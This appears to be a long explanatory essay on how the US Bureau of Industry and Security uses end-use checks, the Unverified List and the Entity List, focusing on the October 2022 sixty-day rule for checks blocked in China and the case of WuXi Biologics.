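# The Unverified List, end-use checks and the 2022 sixty-day rule for China

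## How end-use checks, the Unverified List and the Entity List work

An export control is a legal limit on what may leave a country, who may receive it and what the recipient may do with it. The exporting state can enforce much of this at home, by refusing a license or stopping a shipment at the port. Once the goods are abroad, its officials can check how the buyer uses them only if both the buyer and the buyer's government agree.

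The United States tries to deal with this through end-use checks, in which US officials visit foreign companies that have received American goods or want to. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the checks. It also enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology (items with both civilian and military uses), some less sensitive military items, and many ordinary products. Anything these rules cover is "subject to the EAR" and remains so when it is resold abroad. If a distributor in Singapore sells an American instrument to a factory in China, that sale may need a US license, just as the original export did.

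When a check fails or never happens, BIS can name the foreign company on a public list. A company on the Unverified List can still buy American goods under extra conditions. A company on the Entity List needs a US license for the items listed in its entry, often everything subject to the EAR, and usually does not get one. Since October 2022, BIS has had a timetable linking the two lists. If a government blocks a check, BIS can add the company to the Unverified List after about sixty days and propose it for the Entity List after about sixty more. BIS penalizes the company in order to change the conduct of the government, which in practice is mostly China's.

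### The five steps of a check

*U.S. Export Controls*, a Commerce Department guide for firms that sell to China, sorts end-use checks by timing. A pre-license check takes place while BIS is considering a license application, before anything ships. A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods arrive, and BIS can ask for one even if the goods never needed a license. In both, officials try to establish the company's *bona fides*, meaning its legitimacy and reliability as a recipient of US goods.

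The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), a review of checks related to Russia and Belarus, gives the most detailed public account of the procedure. The auditors reconstructed five steps from interviews with BIS staff.

End-use checks begin with analysts in Washington, whom BIS calls export compliance specialists. They search shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, following a targeting strategy that BIS issues each year, and submit the checks they want for approval. For each check, the specialist tries to get the paperwork from the American exporter: the license and its conditions, the air waybill or invoice, a description of the product and, if possible, a photograph. The description and photograph help the officer at the site recognize a product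 they may never have seen, such as a particular vacuum pump.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the official who will travel works out a date with the US embassy and the government of the country where the check will take place (the host government). At this stage the host government can stop the check without refusing outright. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) lists the ways a host government can do this, including not answering the request and declining to schedule the visit in a timely manner.

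An export control officer, a BIS official posted at a US embassy or consulate, usually does the inspection. The Commerce Department's guide lists seven overseas locations for these officers, including Beijing. BIS can also send a special agent or a "sentinel team", a group of agents who travel abroad for a round of checks. The inspectors visit the shipment's intended destination, ask to see the goods, compare what they find with the license conditions and gather evidence. The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating.

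Back in Washington, the specialist enters the results and the recommended rating in BIS's case system within five days of the check. A supervisor decides the final rating and closes the file. The last step, reporting, depends on that rating.

A *favorable* rating means the buyer is using the item in line with the license and the regulations, and no further action follows. An *unfavorable* rating means there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion to someone else. The specialist then opens an investigative lead and adds the company to an internal watch list, which flags it for closer screening in later license applications. An *unverified* rating means the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company would not cooperate or because the officer could not enter the building, find the business or determine what had happened to the goods. The company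 should then also go on the watch list, and the specialist can nominate it for the Unverified List. BIS's guidance leaves nomination to the specialist's judgment, and the auditors found that specialists often did not nominate companies.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers carried out 676 checks that BIS recorded as mainly about Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 of them favorable. It rated 94 unverified because it could not find out what had happened, more than twice as many as the 38 it rated unfavorable because it caught a buyer misbehaving.

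"Unverified" also covers very different companies. A shell firm with a false address in a trading hub gets this rating, and so does a well-run factory whose ministry never answered the embassy's letter. Outsiders can't tell the two apart by the rating, which reasonably reflects what BIS knows but treats the factory rather harshly.

### What the Unverified List does

BIS started the Unverified List on June 14, 2002, and for its first eleven years a listing had little legal force. A listed name was a "red flag" that required an exporter to inquire further and satisfy itself that the deal involved no forbidden use, after which it could ship as before. Exporters reasonably wondered how they could clear up a suspicion that the government had been unable to.

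In December 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the red flag with fixed conditions. Under its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2013), in force since January 21, 2014, a listing has three effects.

A license exception lets exporters ship certain controlled items without applying for a license. Exceptions don't apply when the buyer is on the Unverified List, so the exporter has to apply for a license for these items, and BIS sees the deal before it happens.

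For goods that need no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the buyer on the Unverified List. *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* still carried the 2013 wording on the government's eCFR in August 2026. The buyer declares the end use, the end user and the country of final destination, and promises not to use the goods or pass them on in ways the EAR forbid. It must give full physical addresses, not a post office box. It also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on any item subject to the EAR in its transactions of the past five years, which lets BIS return to the shipment it originally failed to check. One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties if the exporter keeps a log.

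Finally, the exporter must file an electronic record of every tangible export to the listed buyer, whatever its value or destination, including small shipments that need no license and would normally be exempt. Software and technology sent electronically remain exempt because there is no shipment to record, but the exporter still needs the buyer's statement for them.

BIS expected these requirements to impose "very little economic burden". That seems right in principle, though the estimate leaves out how a supplier may view a customer named on a US government list. The signed statement is odder, because in it a company promises to cooperate with checks that its government may not allow.

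The 2013 rule also separated the grounds for the two lists. Since 2008, BIS had been able to add a company to the Entity List for blocking a check by shutting inspectors out, withholding information or lying, but the same conduct could also put the company on the Unverified List. BIS removed that conduct from the grounds for the Unverified List, which then covered only checks that failed for reasons outside the US government's control. The regulation gives three examples: the company cannot show what became of the goods, nobody can locate or contact the company, or the host government does not cooperate. BIS also stopped listing companies solely because they were affiliated with a listed company. It then removed all 36 existing names from the Unverified List.

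The Bureau of Industry and Security explained the division between the two lists in 2013. If a host government fails to respond, officials wrote, there may be no basis for an Entity List entry, particularly when nothing the company did caused the check to fail. A company that could not be checked for this reason belonged on the Unverified List instead. The October 2022 rule departs from this position.

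BIS removes a company from the Unverified List when it completes a check and is satisfied with the result. If the company's government will not allow a check, the regulation lets BIS accept other proof. The 2013 rule gives the example of the American exporter visiting the company, at the company's request, and supplying enough information to settle the questions about the goods. BIS decides whether such proof is sufficient, so a company can offer it but has no right to be removed on that basis.

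### How the Entity List differs

BIS can put a company on the Unverified List only because it could not verify information about the company. Adding a company to the Entity List requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. According to the Commerce Department, recent grounds for adding Chinese companies to the Entity List include military end uses, diversion of goods to Russia and human rights abuses in Xinjiang.

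An Entity List entry imposes a license requirement. The requirement usually applies whatever the item's classification, so it covers even EAR99 items, a catch-all category that includes low-technology consumer goods most buyers can import without a license. Some entries cover only items on the Commerce Control List, the catalogue of goods that BIS controls by type, or only particular categories within it. License exceptions are unavailable unless the entry allows them. Each entry also states how officials will judge applications. A common policy is a presumption of denial, which means that officials will refuse a license unless the applicant persuades them to grant it.

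For some Chinese companies in supercomputing and advanced chips, a footnote to their Entity List entries extends the license requirement to certain products made outside the United States with American technology, so a foreign chip factory may need a US license to supply them. In September 2025, BIS also applied Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended that rule in November. Under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), the suspension runs through January 10, 2027.

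Suppose an American firm ships a crate to a factory abroad containing $300 worth of steel fittings, which need no license, and a controlled sensor, which the firm would ordinarily ship under a license exception. What the firm must do depends on the factory's status.

| The factory's status | Steel fittings | Controlled sensor |
|---|---|---|
| On neither list | Ship | Ship under the license exception |
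| On the Unverified List | Get the signed statement, file the electronic record, ship | Apply for a license |
| On the Entity List, with an entry for all items | Apply for a license, often against a presumption of denial | Apply for a license, often against a presumption of denial |

If the factory is on the Unverified List, it has to complete some paperwork for the fittings and wait longer for the sensor. Officials may examine the sensor application more closely, but the listing is not a reason to deny it. If the factory is on the Entity List, it will probably lose the whole crate, including the steel fittings, and the next one too.

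### Who decides

BIS runs the Unverified List on its own. A listed company applies for removal in writing, and BIS's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement decides based on evidence of the company's bona fides. That decision is final within the agency.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee consists of representatives of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. Any member can propose a change to the list, and the committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all the members agree to postpone. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

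It is therefore easier to add a company to the Entity List than to remove it. BIS may be satisfied with a company and still be unable to remove it because one department objects. A department that disagrees with a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. Neither committee needs unanimity, so a lone objector can be overruled. Only departments can appeal this way. Companies have had an express right to request removal since 2008, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) wrote it into the regulations, but a company whose request is denied has no further appeal within the agency.

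### Threats that demand an action

The United States can deny an export license without China's cooperation, and the denial keeps a chip out of a Chinese laboratory to the extent that smugglers and rival suppliers do not undo it. An end-use check requires someone in China to let the inspectors in. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this line between brute force and coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. He argued that force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration, and that anything else requires making the other party want to act. Tami Davis Biddle remarks in *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, that military officers tend to dislike hearing that coercion depends on the enemy's cooperation, and this dependence is obvious in end-use checks.

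In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the book, Schelling uses "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone act, as distinct from deterrence, which is meant to stop them from starting. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely because the other side need only stay where it is, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, since otherwise the target can put off compliance forever. The deadline must also leave enough time to comply. Often the punishment must begin first and continue until the target acts, so the side imposing it must be able to sustain it. An Unverified List entry for a blocked company fits this description fairly well, since it is a mild, lasting nuisance that a completed check can end, backed by the threat of something much worse.

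In one of Schelling's examples, from June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the French gave way. This is about as favorable a case as a supply threat can have. Four questions, which also apply to any demand for inspection, help explain why.

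An end-use listing hurts a company, but the decision to admit inspectors may lie with a ministry. Truman faced no such split when he cut off supplies to the French army to make it withdraw, because de Gaulle led both the army and the government. Schelling noticed that pain at one level need not move the level above. German bombs in 1940 might have sent Londoners running, but Churchill was not going to change his decisions for fear of a few casualties, and his government saw the raids as a cause of inefficiency. Similarly, a ministry may care a good deal about a large employer or a prized chipmaker and very little about a small importer of lasers. The listing can work only if the ministry cares more about the company's loss than about keeping its power to exclude foreign officials from the country's factories.

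Truman's threat was believable because the supplies were American and he could simply stop them. Later writers on coercion, developing a point of Schelling's, argue that a target learns little from a threat that a bluffer could make without losing anything. Cutting off a foreign customer means lost sales for American sellers, which gives the threat some weight but also gives the sellers a reason to argue against carrying it out. A published deadline makes the threat more believable, provided that something happens when it passes.

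Compliance is easier to verify for some demands than for others. It was clear whether the French had left the valley, but Schelling warned that "cooperate" is a much looser demand, "inexact and open-ended". A visit to a named factory on a named day is easier to verify than general cooperation with end-use checks, because a ministry can allow ten visits and delay the eleventh, and the two governments can then disagree in good faith about whether it has complied.

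A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if the target believes the assurance that comes with it, which is the promise that compliance will prevent the penalty. Schelling thought such promises especially hard to prove in advance when the threat is compellent, meaning that it demands action rather than restraint. Someone who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" must also persuade the other side that no demand for a second mile will follow, which is hard without a long record of keeping one's word. The division of authority in Washington also limits what BIS can promise. BIS can assure a company that a successful check will take it off the Unverified List, because the regulation provides for that and a BIS official makes the decision. But it cannot promise that the company will stay off the Entity List, because the regulation treats that as a separate determination, the committee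 can list the company on other grounds, and three departments besides Commerce always have a vote.

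## Blocked checks in China before October 2022 and the listing of WuXi Biologics

Before an American officer in Beijing can visit a Chinese factory, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) must approve the check and set the date. MOFCOM also helps run China's export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *China Export Control Information*, so it is a natural counterpart for BIS. Its control over these visits comes from an understanding the two governments signed in 2004 and a ban the ministry announced in 2007.

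### The 2004 understanding and the 2007 ban

China used to limit the number and scope of American officials' checks on semiconductor equipment, according to *Export Controls* (2008), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In April 2004, Under Secretary of Commerce Kenneth Juster and a vice minister of China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) signed the End-Use Visit Understanding, which was supposed to resolve the dispute over these limits.

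*The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), an American summary of the trade meeting where the two sides signed the agreement, describes procedures for visits and a channel for consultation when problems arose. American officials hoped the agreement would lead to more high-technology exports to China. GAO adds that it raised the number of checks China would allow. The agreement's text is classified, so its terms on notice, escorts and the length of a visit are not public.

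GAO did disclose one requirement, that the Chinese buyer must obtain an End-User Statement from MOFCOM for a shipment to fall under the understanding. GAO warned that without this statement, the Commerce Department might be unable to visit at all. The ministry is therefore involved from the time of the sale, long before anyone asks to see the goods.

The understanding seemed to work at first. In October 2004, Juster told reporters that American teams were making their visits on the agreed schedule without "any resistance" and had found no diversions (*China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). He also said that a cooperative government could expect a more flexible American licensing policy in return. But in April 2006 the two ministries were still calling "full implementation" of the understanding essential (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006), which suggests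 that they had not yet achieved it.

In June 2007, BIS reopened the question by introducing a program that let a few trusted Chinese buyers receive controlled goods without individual licenses if they accepted "on-site reviews" by American officials. BIS had not agreed on terms for these reviews with Beijing. In October 2007, the month BIS approved the first five buyers, MOFCOM announced that Chinese entities needed its permission to host foreign governments for interviews or investigations related to export controls. The five companies therefore needed the ministry's permission for the reviews they had already accepted. MOFCOM also asked the Commerce Department to approve no more buyers until the two sides had settled the terms.

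A senior MOFCOM official told GAO in March 2008 that the reviews should follow either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement written for the program. GAO did not give the ministry's reasons. Sovereignty may have been one, since the visitors would be enforcing American law inside Chinese factories, and few governments would let the factories decide whether to allow that.

The program had nearly collapsed by the end of 2008, according to *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*, but in early 2009 MOFCOM agreed to allow site visits, and in exchange BIS approved another Chinese buyer. In both 2004 and 2009, the United States obtained access by offering easier trade, whereas the 2022 rule threatens to cut trade off.

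It is hard to tell how much access this produced. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licenses to export semiconductor equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a post-shipment verification. GAO found that such checks remained limited even after 2004, but the department would not let it publish the number of checks.

The number of visits also doesn't measure how thorough they were. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said in late 2022 that MOFCOM had routinely "constrained" checks while she was in government and had sometimes given American officials only half a day. She also doubted that inspectors could be sure the records they saw had not been doctored, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings, Former BIS Official Says*. This is one official's recollection, and she was arguing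 for a harder line at the time. But half a day is very little time to check a large plant with hundreds of machines, and a ministry that schedules the visits can allow one and still keep it short.

### More than two years without a check

In 2023, Matthew Axelrod, BIS's top enforcement official, told the Senate Banking Committee that before a recent turnaround China had not "scheduled a single end-use check for us in over two years". He credited the turnaround to the October 2022 policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China*.

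The gap was real, but Axelrod did not mention the pandemic, at least in that report. At a Washington conference in June 2022, another Commerce Department official had said that China's zero-tolerance COVID-19 protocols accounted for most of the delay over the previous couple of years, although there had been some opportunities to conduct checks. *Exclusive-Wuxi Biologics takes step to getting off U.S. 'unverified' trade list* (Freifeld, 2022) quotes the official as adding that, "Covid aside," everything depended on MOFCOM agreeing to schedule the pending visits.

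On this account MOFCOM passed up some chances to arrange visits, but for much of the period it could not easily have arranged them even if it had wanted to. The difference matters for judging the later threat, because a ministry that refuses on principle has to change its mind before inspectors can travel, while one limited by quarantine rules may only need the rules to relax. BIS could record either situation as an uncompleted check, and in February 2022 it began listing companies on that basis.

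### WuXi Biologics

On February 8, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 33 Chinese parties to the Unverified List. They included the chipmaking equipment manufacturer Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, a university chemistry laboratory in Hunan, and two optics companies in Yuxi, Yunnan. BIS's *Commerce Adds 33 Parties in the People's Republic of China* (2022) said that a listing did not mean the agency had specific national security concerns about a company. It also quoted Axelrod as saying that the additions would "signal to the PRC government" the importance of its cooperation in scheduling checks.

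Two of the 33 were units of WuXi Biologics, one in the city of Wuxi and the other in Shanghai. The company develops and manufactures biological drugs for other firms, and made ingredients for AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Its shares fell by as much as 32 percent in Hong Kong that morning and were down 23 percent when trading stopped, according to *Wuxi Biologics Halts Trading After Shares Plunge by Record 32%* (Lin and Gu, 2022). The company lost HK$77 billion (about $9.9 billion) in market value, according to a news report carried by Rappler.

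In a statement reproduced in Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *WuXi Biologics Releases Statement Regarding US Commerce Announcement* (2022), the company said it had imported controllers for bioreactors (the tanks in which it grows cells) and certain hollow fiber filters for ten years, with Commerce Department approval, and did not resell them. American officials normally confirmed this on site, it said, but had been unable to complete the process for two years because of the pandemic. The company welcomed inspection "at any time" and pointed out that the Unverified List was not the better-known Entity List.

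WuXi Biologics expected almost no practical harm, because it had already built the factories and needed little more of the equipment. Investors were evidently more worried. They may have confused the two lists, or understood the difference and feared that a listing on the second would follow. Hymson, which makes laser equipment and had one unit among the 33, also said the listing would not have a significant effect, but its shares fell by more than 7 percent.

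So the listing could do far more damage than its legal terms suggest, at least to a company with publicly traded shares. It also gave WuXi Biologics a strong reason to ask MOFCOM for an inspection, and the ministry might well listen to a company of that size. In public, MOFCOM told Washington to correct its "wrongdoings" and return to cooperation.

Chris Chen, the chief executive of WuXi Biologics, expected the company to be on the list for no more than a couple of months, according to BioCentury's *WuXi Biologics sees quick resolution to U.S. action* (2022). The company expected an inspection in April, but a COVID-19 outbreak disrupted it. By mid-June, the company was telling investors that it hoped to resolve the listing of one unit by September and the other by the end of the year.

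American officials visited Wuxi in the last week of June. The Commerce Department confirmed only that an officer had inspected at least one company in the city, but a person familiar with the matter told Freifeld that WuXi Biologics was among those inspected. The company's shares rose as much as 12.2 percent on the news. WuXi Biologics (2022) later confirmed that the Commerce Department had completed the on-site check in June, in coordination with MOFCOM.

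BIS took the Wuxi unit off the list on October 7, more than three months after the visit, while the Shanghai unit was still waiting for an inspection. That was slow, given that the company had done what BIS wanted. Removal is all that a company on the Unverified List can hope to gain from a check, so a delay this long weakens its reason to press for a check.

### The nine removals of October 7, 2022

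WuXi Biologics was one of nine Chinese parties that BIS removed that day, in the same notice that introduced the new policy. In *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022), BIS said it had been able to verify the bona fides of all nine, but it did not say when or how. BIS can accept proof other than a site inspection, so officers may not have inspected every site, but the locations suggest that they traveled.

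All nine were in Jiangsu, the province that includes Wuxi, or in neighboring Anhui. At the conference in June, the Commerce Department official had said that an officer would hopefully go to Anhui in the coming weeks, if new outbreaks did not interfere. Seven of the nine came from the February group, and the addresses BIS published for that group show that removal closely followed location.

| Location | Parties listed in February 2022 | Removed on October 7, 2022 |
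|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu | 6 | 4 |
| Anhui | 3 | 3 |
| Rest of mainland China | 24 | 0 |

The other two parties removed, the Anhui Institute of Metrology and the Hefei Institutes of Physical Science, had been on the list since before February.

The visit to WuXi Biologics took place in June, and the other eight verifications most likely took place between late June and early October. BIS must have finished them all before it published the notice clearing the companies on October 7, so the sixty-day deadline, which had only just begun, did not prompt the inspections.

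Axelrod's statement therefore holds for roughly early 2020 to June 2022, when China seems to have gone more than two years without scheduling a check, but not for the months just before the rule. American officials may have warned MOFCOM privately that something harsher was coming, but the February notice contained no such warning.

### Pressure without a deadline

The February listings may have persuaded MOFCOM to allow the checks, but the pandemic explains the timing about as well. The first known visit came less than five months after the listings, most of the parties cleared were on the February list, and at least one had lost a great deal of money. However, WuXi Biologics was expecting inspectors as early as April and blamed COVID-19 when they did not come. Either the listing had persuaded MOFCOM within two months, or the ministry had never objected much to this visit.

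The locations of the cleared organizations also suggest that MOFCOM was not responding mainly to economic harm, because it would then probably have started with the most valuable companies, wherever they were. BIS instead cleared a turbine blade maker, a mold company and a metrology institute in two adjoining provinces, while WuXi Biologics' Shanghai unit stayed on the list. This looks like an officer's travel route reopening, although MOFCOM may also have chosen to open one region at a time. The listings probably helped decide whom the officer visited once travel resumed, but there is much less evidence that they caused it to resume.

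They did not clear the backlog. After eight months, 26 of the 33 parties were still on the Unverified List, and the penalty for leaving them there had not grown. In February, the Bureau of Industry and Security had repeated its 2013 position that a check blocked by a host government might not be enough to put a party on the Entity List. MOFCOM could reasonably conclude that delay would bring nothing worse. The ministry had no deadline, so it never had to refuse anything, as Schelling had warned.

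A few visits also let MOFCOM present itself as cooperative. On October 10, a ministry official said that the nine removals resulted from both sides' efforts and showed that cooperation could produce solutions. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) quotes the same official complaining that the United States had nonetheless added 31 more Chinese parties to the list. MOFCOM had a point, since the list grew by a net 22 names on the day of the removals. BIS could answer that there were still many companies it had not been able to check.

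This modest resumption of visits began before the sixty-day rule, so any estimate of the rule's effect has to start from it. The pace picked up afterwards. On December 15, ten weeks into the new policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) announced the removal of another 25 parties after successful checks, nearly three times as many as in October.

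## The sixty-day rule of October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its regulations so that it could add a company to the Entity List because the company's government had kept American inspectors out. The same day, Matthew Axelrod, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, issued a memorandum, *Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks*. He gave governments sixty days to allow a check before BIS acted against the company, and sixty more before BIS proposed it for the Entity List.

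The regulation is binding law, while the memorandum sets out how Axelrod's officials meant to use the new power. The regulation took effect at once and without public comment because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The regulation contains no sixty-day period and does not define a "sustained" lack of cooperation, so BIS can lengthen, shorten or abandon the timetable without amending the regulation.

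BIS also published its broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that day. MOFCOM could meet the sixty-day rule's demand by allowing end-use checks, but no number of checks would lift these much larger controls, so the timing is unlikely to have made MOFCOM more willing to cooperate.

### What the regulation changed

Section 744.11 of the EAR already listed a "significant risk" of acting against American interests as a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. BIS added that a company may pose such a risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". BIS gives the example of a host government whose sustained lack of cooperation prevents BIS from determining whether the company complies with the EAR.

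The paragraph on blocked checks, (b)(4), now has two parts. Part (i) keeps the older ground of obstruction by the company, including "dilatory or evasive conduct" that makes a check useless. The company need not refuse outright, but its conduct must be connected in some way to the check's failure. Officials still use this ground. Evasive conduct during checks was among the reasons for a batch of 26 Entity List additions in October 2024, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

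Part (ii) applies when a company is already on the Unverified List and its government has persistently failed to schedule and facilitate the check, even if the company has done nothing wrong. The End-User Review Committee must also believe that reviewing exports to the company in advance would help BIS prevent violations. Because the paragraph mentions license conditions as well as denial, the committee could decide to judge the company's license applications case by case rather than under a presumption of denial, which part (ii) does not require.

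In explaining the rule, BIS wrote that a foreign government's "sustained and deliberate" prevention of a check is contrary to American interests. The regulation omits the word "deliberate" and refers only to a lack of cooperation. It might therefore cover a ministry that could not arrange visits because of a quarantine, even though BIS's explanation would not.

BIS's reasoning about the two lists is also a little strained. In the same notice, officials repeated their old position that a failed check may not be enough to justify an Entity List entry. After sixty days, they will usually have learned something about the company's government but nothing more about the company. The "specific and articulable facts" that the regulation requires for an entry would then be mostly a record of unanswered requests.

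The committee could arguably add a blocked company that had never been on the Unverified List. The general sentence about circumstances outside a company's control is not restricted to companies on that list, and part (ii), which contains the restriction, is one item in an expressly illustrative list. Axelrod's timetable, however, does not provide for such an addition.

### The two sixty-day periods

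The first period starts when BIS requests a check, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. If the host government has not allowed the check within sixty days, BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List. The second period starts with that listing. If another sixty days pass without a check, BIS begins the interagency process for adding the company to the Entity List.

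For companies already on the Unverified List, Axelrod started the second sixty-day period immediately, so it ran from October 7 to December 6, 2022. The 31 Chinese parties that BIS added on October 7, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), faced the same December 6 date if the Chinese government had prevented the check.

| Step | Check first requested on October 7, 2022 | Company already on the Unverified List |
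|---|---|---|
| BIS begins adding the company to the Unverified List | December 6, 2022 (day 60) | Already done |
| BIS begins the Entity List process | February 4, 2023 (day 120), at the earliest | December 6, 2022 |
| Last day for the committee to vote, if its chair circulates the proposal at once | March 6, 2023 | January 5, 2023 |

Day 120 is the earliest date because the second period starts only once the company is on the Unverified List, and BIS must first prepare a notice. If that takes three weeks, every later date moves by three weeks. Akin Gump warned that a company could go from no listing to the Entity List shortly after four months, but five or six months seems more realistic.

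A company on the Unverified List could not easily tell whether the second sixty-day period applied to it. For all 31 additions, BIS gave only the list's general ground, which also covers companies that have left their address or cannot produce the goods. The law firms Akin Gump and Torres Trade Law pointed out that BIS had not identified which companies were listed because of their government.

A company may not know about the first period either, because BIS sometimes sends its request only to the foreign government. The company may then learn of the request only when its name appears on the Unverified List. American suppliers are even less likely to hear of a request, and Akin Gump suggested that they find ways to learn about requests for checks from their foreign customers.

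The deadline was demanding for BIS too. There were 57 listed parties, 31 of them new and 26 still listed from February 2022, in places as far apart as Dandong, on the North Korean border, and Yulin, in the far south. If all of them were waiting for a visit, American officers would have had to inspect almost one a day until December 6, including weekends, and MOFCOM would have had to arrange each visit.

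### What officials still decide

Neither deadline guarantees a listing. The law firm Winston & Strawn called the policy one of "automatic consideration", which seems right.

At the first deadline, BIS has to judge why the check has not happened. A ministry that offers a visit on day 70, or allows half a day to inspect a very large plant, has neither refused nor fully cooperated. BIS has to make a similar judgment at the second step, which applies when the lack of cooperation is "sustained", according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's (2022) summary of the memorandum. BIS could therefore excuse a ministry that had begun to schedule visits but was behind.

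After the second deadline, the End-User Review Committee decides. If the proposal does not win a majority, the company can remain on the Unverified List.

Some companies have stayed on the Unverified List for years after December 6, 2022. In July 2026 the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still listed seven of the 31 companies added in October 2022 and four of the 33 added that February. One of the seven is the Wuhan Institute of Biological Products, a vaccine maker. BIS may have listed some of these companies for reasons unrelated to MOFCOM, or it may have judged the ministry cooperative enough overall.

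BIS may also miss its own deadlines by accident. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), a review of checks on goods shipped to China and Hong Kong, found that BIS's case system cannot alert officials to outstanding checks, so they have to look up each one by hand. BIS managers learned only from the auditors that some approved checks had never taken place. Officials who lose track of a request will probably not notice when sixty days have passed.

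BIS can also act before the sixty days are up. In September 2022, it gave itself the power to tell an individual exporter, even orally, that supplying a particular company requires a license. BIS must apply the same "significant risk" test as for the Entity List, but it does not have to wait for the committee. MOFCOM therefore could not assume that a Chinese company was safe for the full sixty days.

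Still, a published timetable makes it more awkward to do nothing, because legislators can easily ask about an expired deadline. In November 2022, Representative Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was planning a 90-day review of BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022). The government also showed that it would use the second step. That December, it moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra.

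### Penalizing a company for its government's conduct

The main objection to the rule is that it penalizes companies for their government's actions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* (2022) said the policy escalates restrictions regardless of whether the company or its government is responsible. In China, a company may be unable to comply lawfully without MOFCOM's permission. It could use every American part as declared, ask for an inspection in writing and still lose its suppliers.

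Defenders of the rule can reply that the Entity List is a precaution and does not depend on guilt. If nobody can confirm where an American laser is, it could be in a missile factory, regardless of whether the company or the Chinese government blocked the inspection. BIS argued similarly in its notice that without timely checks it is less able to prevent diversion. Nazak Nikakhtar, the former acting head of BIS, called Axelrod "absolutely correct" and thought that a company BIS could not adequately check belonged on the Entity List.

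The reply is right that a company's good conduct doesn't reassure an exporter if nobody can confirm it. But the risk is not quite the same when a ministry blocks a check as when a factory's manager does. The manager's refusal is some evidence about that factory. If the ministry turns every inspector away, its refusals provide no evidence about any particular factory, so the risk remains what it was when BIS requested the check. A ministry's refusal is more informative if it selectively blocks visits to the sites with the most to hide.

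Most buyers also go unchecked. Each year BIS verifies far less than 1 percent of exports to China and Hong Kong after shipment. A company whose check the ministry blocked differs from other unchecked buyers mainly in that BIS had some reason to choose it. That reason may be a good one, but BIS had it before the ministry blocked the check.

The precautionary argument therefore supports requiring licenses for goods that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It is a much weaker case for the usual Entity List entry, which covers everything, even steel fittings. An entry that broad makes more sense as pressure on the Chinese government. If the aim is precaution, BIS should first list the companies that hold the riskiest goods and keep them listed until someone has checked them. If the aim is to put pressure on MOFCOM, BIS should first list the companies the ministry most wants to protect and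 remove them promptly once the ministry gives way.

The timetable is also oddly narrow, covering only checks that a government prevents. A buyer that ignores BIS or has disappeared from its address faces no deadline, and often no listing. In fiscal year 2023, which began six days before the memorandum, BIS rated 65 Russia-related checks unverified, but only 8 led to a place on the Unverified List, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The auditors examined the case of one company that had not answered BIS and had no premises in Hong Kong, where its buyer was supposed to be. The inspecting officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. An honest factory whose government prevents a check could be treated more harshly than this company was.

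### What a blocked company can do

Akin Gump advised foreign companies to arrange the check quickly once they received a request. In mainland China, that means preparing the records and pressing MOFCOM for a date.

Some listed organizations are much better placed than others to press MOFCOM. The October additions included two bodies of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a geological institute and several universities, as well as DK Laser, a company in an industrial park in Hunan. The research institutes belong to the state, so BIS was penalizing one part of the Chinese government to influence another. State ownership may give the institutes better access to MOFCOM, although the ministry may not care much about another agency's chemistry laboratory. A small private company probably has to hope that more important ones want the same thing. The shared December deadline may have helped by giving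 dozens of organizations a reason to approach the ministry at once.

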